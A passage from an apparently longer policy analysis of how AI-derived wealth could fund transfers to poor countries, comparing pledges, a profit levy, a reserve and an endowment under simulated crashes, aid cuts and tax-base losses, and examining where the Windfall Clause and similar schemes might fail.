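Exchange therefore seems to help, mostly by bringing payers back after a dispute, though they still paid late. These four transfers were chosen because they lasted, so they can't show how often such arrangements fail. Two of the payers had also committed to many years at a time, so exchange may not be the only reason they continued. An income floor modeled on these transfers would need a rule that continues the old payment during negotiations. Otherwise, a reserve holding 18 months of payments would run out less than halfway through a forty-month gap.

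### Useful countries and poor countries

Transfers made in exchange for something tend to favor countries that are useful to the payer. Poland receives €924.9 million from the current EEA and Norway Grants, while Malawi, which is many times poorer, receives nothing from them. If AI-rich countries paid for minerals or military bases, a small country with neither, such as the Gambia, might get little however poor its people were.

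Defenders of exchange can reply that aid without a formal bargain has also followed donors' interests. Alberto Alesina and David Dollar found in *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?* (2000) that colonial history and votes at the United Nations helped explain who received aid, often better than need did. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006) found that American aid to a country rose by an average of 59% while it held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, then fell back soon after it left.

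This finding weakens the case for a purely charitable transfer, but it should also worry people who support giving money in exchange for something. The extra money stopped when the two-year term ended because the government's vote no longer mattered, even though the poor in those countries were no better off.

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing directly to it. On that view, a country's usefulness should not affect its citizens' claim. In some cases they prefer sharing technology to sending money, partly because aid comes with conditions and distortions. They concede that their argument from human rights weakens once people's basic needs are met. That matters little for an income floor in very poor countries, but it would matter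 for a dividend paid to everyone.

The European transfers suggest how payments made in exchange for something can still go to the countries that need them. Norway and Switzerland buy market access from the EU as a whole. The members with the most valuable markets do the bargaining, and the EU insists that the payments go to its poorer members. Under the draft Swiss agreement, the main part of the money goes to states whose income per head is below 90% of the EU average, according to a text published by the Council of the EU.

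An AI transfer could copy this if a group of countries negotiated together and gave poorer members a larger share of the proceeds per person. In an African bloc, Nigeria and Kenya might supply much of the bargaining power while Burundi received more money per person. The larger members would then have a reason to leave and make their own deals. The EU can prevent separate deals because it runs trade policy for all its members, a power no African body has yet.

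### What AI-rich countries might want

Clare and colleagues describe benefit sharing as a possible way to gain customers, allies and support for safety rules. The table adds data, minerals and stability, and covers whether recipients could later withhold each return. If recipients can't withhold a return, the payer has less reason to keep paying.

| Return | Who could offer it | Could they withhold it later? |
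|---|---|---|
| Customers for AI | Countries with large or growing markets | Yes, by taxing or blocking services |
| Data | Countries with rare languages or large health records | Only new data |
| Minerals | A few producers | Yes, until buyers find substitutes |
| Stability | Neighbours and fragile states | Yes, but it can resemble a threat |
| Cooperation on safety | Countries with chips, data centres or AI firms | Yes, by leaving the agreement |

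Access to customers helps sustain the European transfers, but the poorest countries have few customers to offer. Clare and colleagues calculate that a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries in January 2025. Rising incomes and cheaper AI could make these markets more valuable. A transfer would speed this up because some recipients would spend part of it on AI services. Companies might then lobby for the payments to continue.

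Data is a weaker basis for a recurring transfer because a company can keep a copy. Minerals can give the countries that mine them more lasting influence. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines more than two-thirds of the world's cobalt, and in 2025 it suspended exports and then limited them with quotas. But high prices encourage buyers to look for substitutes, and the governments that control mines may not intend to share the proceeds with poorer neighbours.

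Cooperation on safety could give paying countries a reason to continue for as long as dangerous AI remains a threat. Clare and colleagues suggest making benefits conditional on joining international safety efforts. Countries might accept limits on risky development if they could count on a share of the gains from those who stayed ahead. The money would also make "losing" a race to build powerful systems less damaging. Sharing the technology itself could instead intensify the race by helping a lagging country catch up enough to compete. Cash does this less directly, though a government could spend it on chips.

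Their model for such a bargain is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology alongside safeguards. The 1970 nuclear non-proliferation treaty built on a similar exchange, and nearly every state has joined. The treaty has lasted for over half a century but has produced little money. The International Atomic Energy Agency's main fund for technical cooperation aims to collect roughly €100 million a year in voluntary contributions. Countries with no prospect of building a bomb had little to trade, and the same could be true of countries with no prospect of building advanced AI.

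In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that these strategic motives would strengthen the United States and China at the expense of everyone else. Poorer countries would have to choose between two suppliers, much as they did between Cold War donors. Wiaterek and Snoeij point to earlier schemes that promised benefits from genetic resources and outer space but rarely shifted power towards poorer countries. They look instead to countries with their own bargaining power, such as India, which they describe as OpenAI's second-largest market.

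Clare and colleagues recognise part of this danger. A leading AI state might require recipients to use its companies' cloud services or stop developing rival models. It might also withdraw promised benefits after recipients had planned around them, leaving the recipients worse off than if they had never relied on the offer. Clare and colleagues propose stronger commitment and accountability but don't specify a mechanism.

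If a government broke a safety agreement, stopping cash payments to its citizens would punish people who had no part in the decision. A better design might suspend benefits to the government, such as computing power or investment, while continuing payments to individuals. The paying country would lose some influence, but recipients could rely on the money.

### Surveys on global sharing

In the Collective Intelligence Project's 2026 Global Dialogues survey of 1,041 people, shared human knowledge was the most popular reason overall for sharing AI wealth. But compensation for lost jobs led in Europe, by 41% to 39%, and 50% of respondents in the Middle East and North Africa chose it.

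For a new global AI fund, 52% of respondents preferred management by a small expert team, but 69% preferred a large representative council once the fund operated worldwide. Respondents also preferred a future of guaranteed jobs to one of guaranteed income, by 52% to 39%. A campaign for cash payments could therefore lose support if voters saw it as a plan to replace work.

These answers provide little evidence about whether people would pay to share AI wealth. The published results cover how and why to share it, but include no question about whether respondents would accept higher taxes or smaller domestic benefits to fund it.

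Larger surveys have asked about that cost. *Majority Support for Global Redistributive and Climate Policies* (2025), by Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch, reports on surveys of 40,680 people in 20 high- and middle-income countries. Majorities, including in rich countries, supported a tax on millionaires everywhere to finance low-income countries that met international climate standards.

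A second set of surveys covered 8,000 people in France, Germany, Spain, the UK and the United States. Respondents considered a worldwide limit on carbon emissions, with the revenue from selling permits funding a basic income of about $30 a month for every adult on Earth. They were told that this would lift 700 million people out of extreme poverty but that the typical person in their own country would lose money. Three quarters of the Europeans and just over half of the Americans still supported it.

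Respondents might have said yes to look generous, so the researchers also used a list experiment. Respondents saw a list of policies and reported only how many they supported, which hid their opinion of any single policy. Comparing answers to lists with and without the global scheme gave no clear sign that respondents had exaggerated their support.

Even if the answers are sincere, they may overstate the support the scheme would have after a real campaign. Respondents heard a neutral description, with no opposing party or advertisements. The scheme was also meant to slow climate change, which would benefit the payers too. An AI dividend would have to offer them some other benefit. American support matters most for an AI transfer, and it was the lowest of the five countries.

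### Whether stated support predicts budgets

Aid spending has not matched these opinions. The UN asks rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, but only five of 31 OECD donors met that target in 2023, as Clare and colleagues note.

The cuts of 2025 provide a rough test of whether public opinion determines aid budgets. Support for maintaining or increasing aid was similar in France, Germany and the United States and slightly lower in the UK, so the UK would be expected to have made the largest cut. Instead it cut aid by about a tenth, while the United States cut it by more than half. Four countries in one year can't establish a general rule, but they give no reason to assume that a government will maintain aid because polls favour it.

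One likely reason is that people who support a foreign transfer rarely choose a candidate because of it. Politicians can cut the transfer and keep those voters if they satisfy them on prices, taxes and health care. A company that stands to lose customers or an export quota has more reason to complain, and it usually knows which ministry to contact. Norway's fish exporters have a similar stake in the next agreement with the EU. An AI transfer would be safer if some firms, workers or officials in the paying countries also stood to lose if it ended.

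## Test four designs against the same bad years

No AI-funded transfer has been through a crash, a hostile government or the loss of a large taxpayer, but a worked example can show where each kind of design would lose money. Each of the four designs below has a promised payout of $100 billion a year in constant dollars for fifteen years. That is enough to pay about 370 million people $270 a year, the amount used in the Kenyan trial.

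- **Pledges:** governments pledge money every three years, and the largest payer gives a third of it.
- **Levy:** AI companies pay a fixed share of their profits.
- **Levy with reserve:** the same levy, plus a reserve of $150 billion (1.5 years of payments) that is full at the start.
- **Endowment:** a fund owns $2.5 trillion of AI shares and pays out 4% of their current value each year.

All four designs face the same three events. In year 4, AI profits and share prices halve, then recover in equal steps over five years. In year 7, the largest government payer cuts its contribution by 57%. In year 11, a quarter of the levy's tax base leaves.

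Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* estimates that an "AI correction" would cut the value of the Norwegian oil fund's shares by 53%, which is close to the halving used here. The 57% is the size of the US aid cut in 2025. The OECD's figures imply that the United States had supplied about 30% of all aid the year before, so it is realistic for one payer to give a third of the total. The loss of a quarter of the tax base is a guess, because there is no AI levy to learn from.

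### Simplifications

- The AI crash does not affect government pledges. Aid grew during the recession of 2020, but a long AI slump could do more damage to tax revenue.
- Governments hold every pledging round on time and pay in full. After year 7, the largest payer never reverses its cut and nobody else fills the gap.
- Companies pay the levy directly to the fund, so the government cut in year 7 does not reduce it.
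- The tax base that leaves in year 11 never returns.
- Apart from the crash, AI profits stay flat. The endowment otherwise earns 4% a year after inflation, exactly what it pays out, so its value changes only with the crash and recovery.
- The reserve keeps its value but earns nothing, and the fund cannot refill it because the levy never raises more than $100 billion.
- There are no running costs, and each payment depends on that year's revenue or share price.

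### What each design pays

The first table gives the yearly payments in billions of dollars.

| Year | Pledges | Levy | Levy with reserve | Endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 5 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| 6 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| 7 | 81 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| 8 | 81 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| 9–10 | 81 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 11–15 | 81 | 75 | 75 | 100 |

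The second compares the results with the $1,500 billion that each design promised.

| Design | Total paid | Share of promise | Worst year | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges | 1,329 | 89% | 81 | 81 |
| Levy | 1,225 | 82% | 50 | 75 |
| Levy with reserve | 1,375 | 92% | 75 | 75 |
| Endowment | 1,350 | 90% | 50 | 100 |

The levy with a reserve pays the most, though partly because its reserve is exactly the right size for the first crash. The reserve adds only its own $150 billion to the total. Its main benefit is timing, since recipients still get $270 each in year 4, when the plain levy and the endowment pay $135.

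The reserve is empty by the end of year 8, so recipients bear the whole loss when part of the tax base leaves in year 11. A full reserve would have covered the $25 billion annual loss for six years. After that, the fund would still need a new source of money.

A levy can also lose its base without any company moving. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that if AI can do all essential work, the scarce input will be the physical equipment it runs on, such as computers and robots. More and more income would then go to the owners of that equipment. A levy on AI developers alone, or an endowment that held only their shares, could miss much of this income. Growiec and his co-authors conclude that shared ownership of capital, or a basic income funded by taxes on it, is most likely to reduce inequality for good. Their argument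 does not address whether politicians will keep sharing the income.

The totals also leave out what each fund still owns. After year 15, the endowment has $2.5 trillion and can keep paying, while payments from pledges continue only if governments agree on a sixth round.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one assumption and gives the total paid over fifteen years, in billions of dollars.

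| Change | Pledges | Levy | Levy with reserve | Endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | 1,225 | 1,375 | 1,350 |
| Only 86% of pledged money arrives | 1,143 | 1,225 | 1,375 | 1,350 |
| A second crash in year 12 | 1,329 | 1,120 | 1,270 | 1,210 |
| A government takes a third of the endowment in year 7 | 1,329 | 1,225 | 1,375 | 1,060 |
| Recovery takes ten years | 1,329 | 1,108 | 1,258 | 1,225 |
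| A treasury collects a third of the levy and keeps 57% of that from year 7 | 1,329 | 1,083 | 1,233 | 1,350 |

The best design changes from row to row, but the plain levy never comes first. Pledges do best when the trouble is in the AI industry, because general taxation funds them. The endowment does best when a treasury keeps part of the levy, and worst when a government takes part of the endowment.

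The row for late or missing pledges assumes that 86% of pledged money arrives, which is the Global Fund's recent rate. Much of the Global Fund's shortfall came from the United States, and the year 7 cut already represents a large payer pulling back, so the 86% row partly counts the same problem twice. At 92%, the rate in the Global Fund's previous round, pledges would pay $1,223 billion, almost the same as the plain levy. The main comparison also assumes that no round fails. If each of the four renewals had a 97% chance of success, the expected total from pledges would be about $1,257 billion.

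The largest payer's 57% cut is an average across all American aid. US contributions to the UN system fell by 87.2%, according to the OECD. A cut that deep would reduce payments to $71 billion a year and the total to $1,238 billion.

Other payers sometimes fill such a gap. The United States cut its aid to Ukraine by 91% in 2025, but 23 other donor countries gave more. Total aid to Ukraine, including money from the EU's institutions (much of it loans), rose by 18.7%. Aid to sub-Saharan Africa, counted the same way, fell by 23%. A transfer to the world's poorest people would probably fare more like aid to Africa, since few of those people live near the payers' borders.

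Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's fund, has warned that markets could take a decade to recover from a depression, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF*. He added that tax revenue could fall just as unemployment raised the cost of benefits. In a crash that long or deep, governments might cut their pledges too, and the pledge column in the ten-year row would be too optimistic.

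Assuming that share prices halve may also be too mild for AI companies. The 53% fall in the Norwegian scenario is for shares in companies of all kinds worldwide, and AI shares would probably fall further. If they lost three quarters of their value and recovered over five years, the endowment would pay $1,275 billion in total and only $25 billion in year 4. If the endowment instead held Norway's mix of about 70% shares and 27% bonds, it would lose 35% in the Norwegian scenario. It would then pay $1,395 billion in total, more than any design in the main comparison, and $65 billion in its worst year.

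Bonds do not help in every crisis. Norges Bank Investment Management estimates that its bonds would gain 10% in the AI scenario but lose 15% in a regional debt crisis. A $150 billion reserve held in similar bonds would be worth $165 billion in the first case and $127.5 billion in the second.

**Seizure** of a third of the endowment would be about as large a loss as a severe geopolitical crisis could cause. Norges Bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* estimates that trade barriers, limits on foreign investment and other upheavals could cut the value of Norway's fund by 30% to 40%. But a government may never return the assets it seizes, whereas share prices may recover after a crisis.

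The endowment could protect recipients better by paying 4% of its average value over five years. Its lowest annual payment would then be $67 billion instead of $50 billion, but it would pay about $29 billion less in total. It could even pay the full $100 billion every year and still have about $2.1 trillion after year 15 if prices recovered, but only about $500 billion if they never did. In year 4, the trustees would have to choose how much to pay without knowing whether prices would recover.

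Assuming flat profits leaves out growth, the main reason to link a transfer to AI. If the endowment's shares earned 7% a year instead of 4%, the year 15 payment would be about $151 billion, and at 1% it would be $65 billion.

### Whether anyone would adopt these designs

The example assumes that each design is already in place, and it can't show how likely that is. The chance of adoption may matter more than any of the differences above. In the main comparison, the best design pays only 12% more than the worst. If the levy with a reserve had a 10% chance of adoption, the plain levy would need only about an 11.3% chance to have a higher expected total.

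All four designs would be hard to start. The largest government payer would owe $33 billion a year, more than the $29 billion the United States spent on all its aid in 2025. The levy would take about 26% of the latest annual profits of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia combined. The endowment would need about 34 times the value of the shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund.

The features that protect a transfer can also make it harder to adopt. *The Windfall Clause* compares its contract with a fund that would acquire shares in AI companies straight away. Companies might be less willing to agree to the fund because it would cost them more in expectation. They would give something up even if no windfall came.

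The example also can't show how likely the three events are, or whether one would make another more likely. For instance, an AI crash could bring a hostile government to power, and that government might then cut its pledge and tax the endowment.

### The decision most likely to end the Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is most likely to end when a company's board decides whether to pay its first very large bill. Suppose a company owes $267.5 billion, the amount due on profits of 2% of world output, and fighting the claim would cost $1 billion. If the worst a court could do was order full payment, then, leaving aside damage to the company's reputation, refusing would be cheaper unless the company put its chance of losing above 99.6%.

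The company could also break the contract before the windfall arrived, perhaps by licensing its technology to a firm that had not signed. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, explains why a court might then award little. English judges value a lost chance by how likely it was, and they ignore it if they consider it "remote speculation". They also generally won't order a company to break a deal with another firm that acted in good faith. The analysis suggests that similar problems would probably arise in other common-law countries, though it does not test this under American law.

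*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) is more optimistic. In its model, companies racing to build powerful AI rarely want to withdraw from the clause, even after they learn how capable their rivals are. But a company that has already won has much less reason to keep a shared promise than companies still in the race, which have something to gain from it.

The most useful change would be for the company to hand over shares when it signs. Even a promise of shares would be safer than a promise of cash, because English courts are more willing to enforce the delivery of a unique class of shares. Shares would also make the payments steadier. Under the clause's brackets, payments fall by a larger percentage than profits, so keeping that company's payments level through the year 4 crash and recovery would take a reserve of about 2.9 years of payments, almost twice the reserve in the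 example.

### The decision most likely to end the global dividend

The weakest decision in the global dividend depends on who funds it, which Yelizarova leaves open. One option is for AI developers to make companies that replace many of their workers pay into a global fund in return for access to advanced AI. Yelizarova recognises that this could collapse as soon as it became inconvenient. A single developer could end it by offering access without the charge.

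If governments pay instead, the greatest danger is that the largest one could cut its payment in any yearly budget. A ten-year commitment, extended by one year every year, would help most. In the example, a government that stopped extending its commitment in year 7 would still owe everything up to year 15, so the pledges would deliver the full $1,500 billion.

That result holds only if the payer honours what it has already promised. American law makes such long promises difficult, so the dividend could be funded by rolling commitments from other governments, with American money as a bonus.

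### The decision most likely to end the Global Justice Fund

The greatest danger to the Global Justice Fund is that a legislature repeals the wealth tax during the first decade. If the fund's assets grew evenly towards their 2035 target, a repeal after four years would leave it with 40% of the planned assets.

The tax would also face opposition from many people besides billionaires. In 2026 it would apply to about 71 million adults with between €1.1 million and €5.5 million each, but only about 29,000 in the top bracket. Exempting the smaller millionaires would give up about a quarter of the wealth tax's revenue in the first decade. In the richest regions, as much as 4% to 7% of the population would pay. The Global Justice Project itself warns of possible "fierce opposition from beyond just the ultra-rich".

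A government could replace ten yearly taxes with a single tax debt that people could pay in instalments. Several countries did something similar after the Second World War, and West Germany charged the largest fortunes 50%. To end a tax like this early, a later legislature would have to forgive debts that rich people already owed, which is harder to defend than ending next year's tax. It could still do so, and a single large tax might be harder to pass.

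### The decision most likely to end a national fund's foreign share

The national legislators who divide up the fund's money are the people most likely to end a foreign share. Roll Call reports that Sanders's fund is meant to pay for housing and other public needs as well as a dividend for Americans, so a foreign share would compete with all of these. A legislator who wanted more money for any of them could take it from foreigners, who cannot vote.

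Even the domestic part of such a fund has developed slowly. OpenAI and the White House had discussed a donated stake for more than a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that the US government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but as of June had no legal way to give the public shares in AI companies.

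Giving the foreign share its own stock when the fund begins would protect it best. A tenth of Sanders's proposed $7 trillion fund would be $700 billion, which at a 4% payout could pay $270 a year to each of about 104 million people. If the ban on selling shares also applied to the foreign part and dividends were 1%, it could pay only 26 million people. A tenth of a 5% stake in OpenAI, at the $850 billion valuation Stan reports, could pay about 630,000 people the same amount at a 4% payout.

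A later Congress could still take the shares back from their separate owner, as the government does in the seizure example. But it would have to pass a law to do so, whereas Congress could end a yearly foreign payment by leaving it out of the budget.
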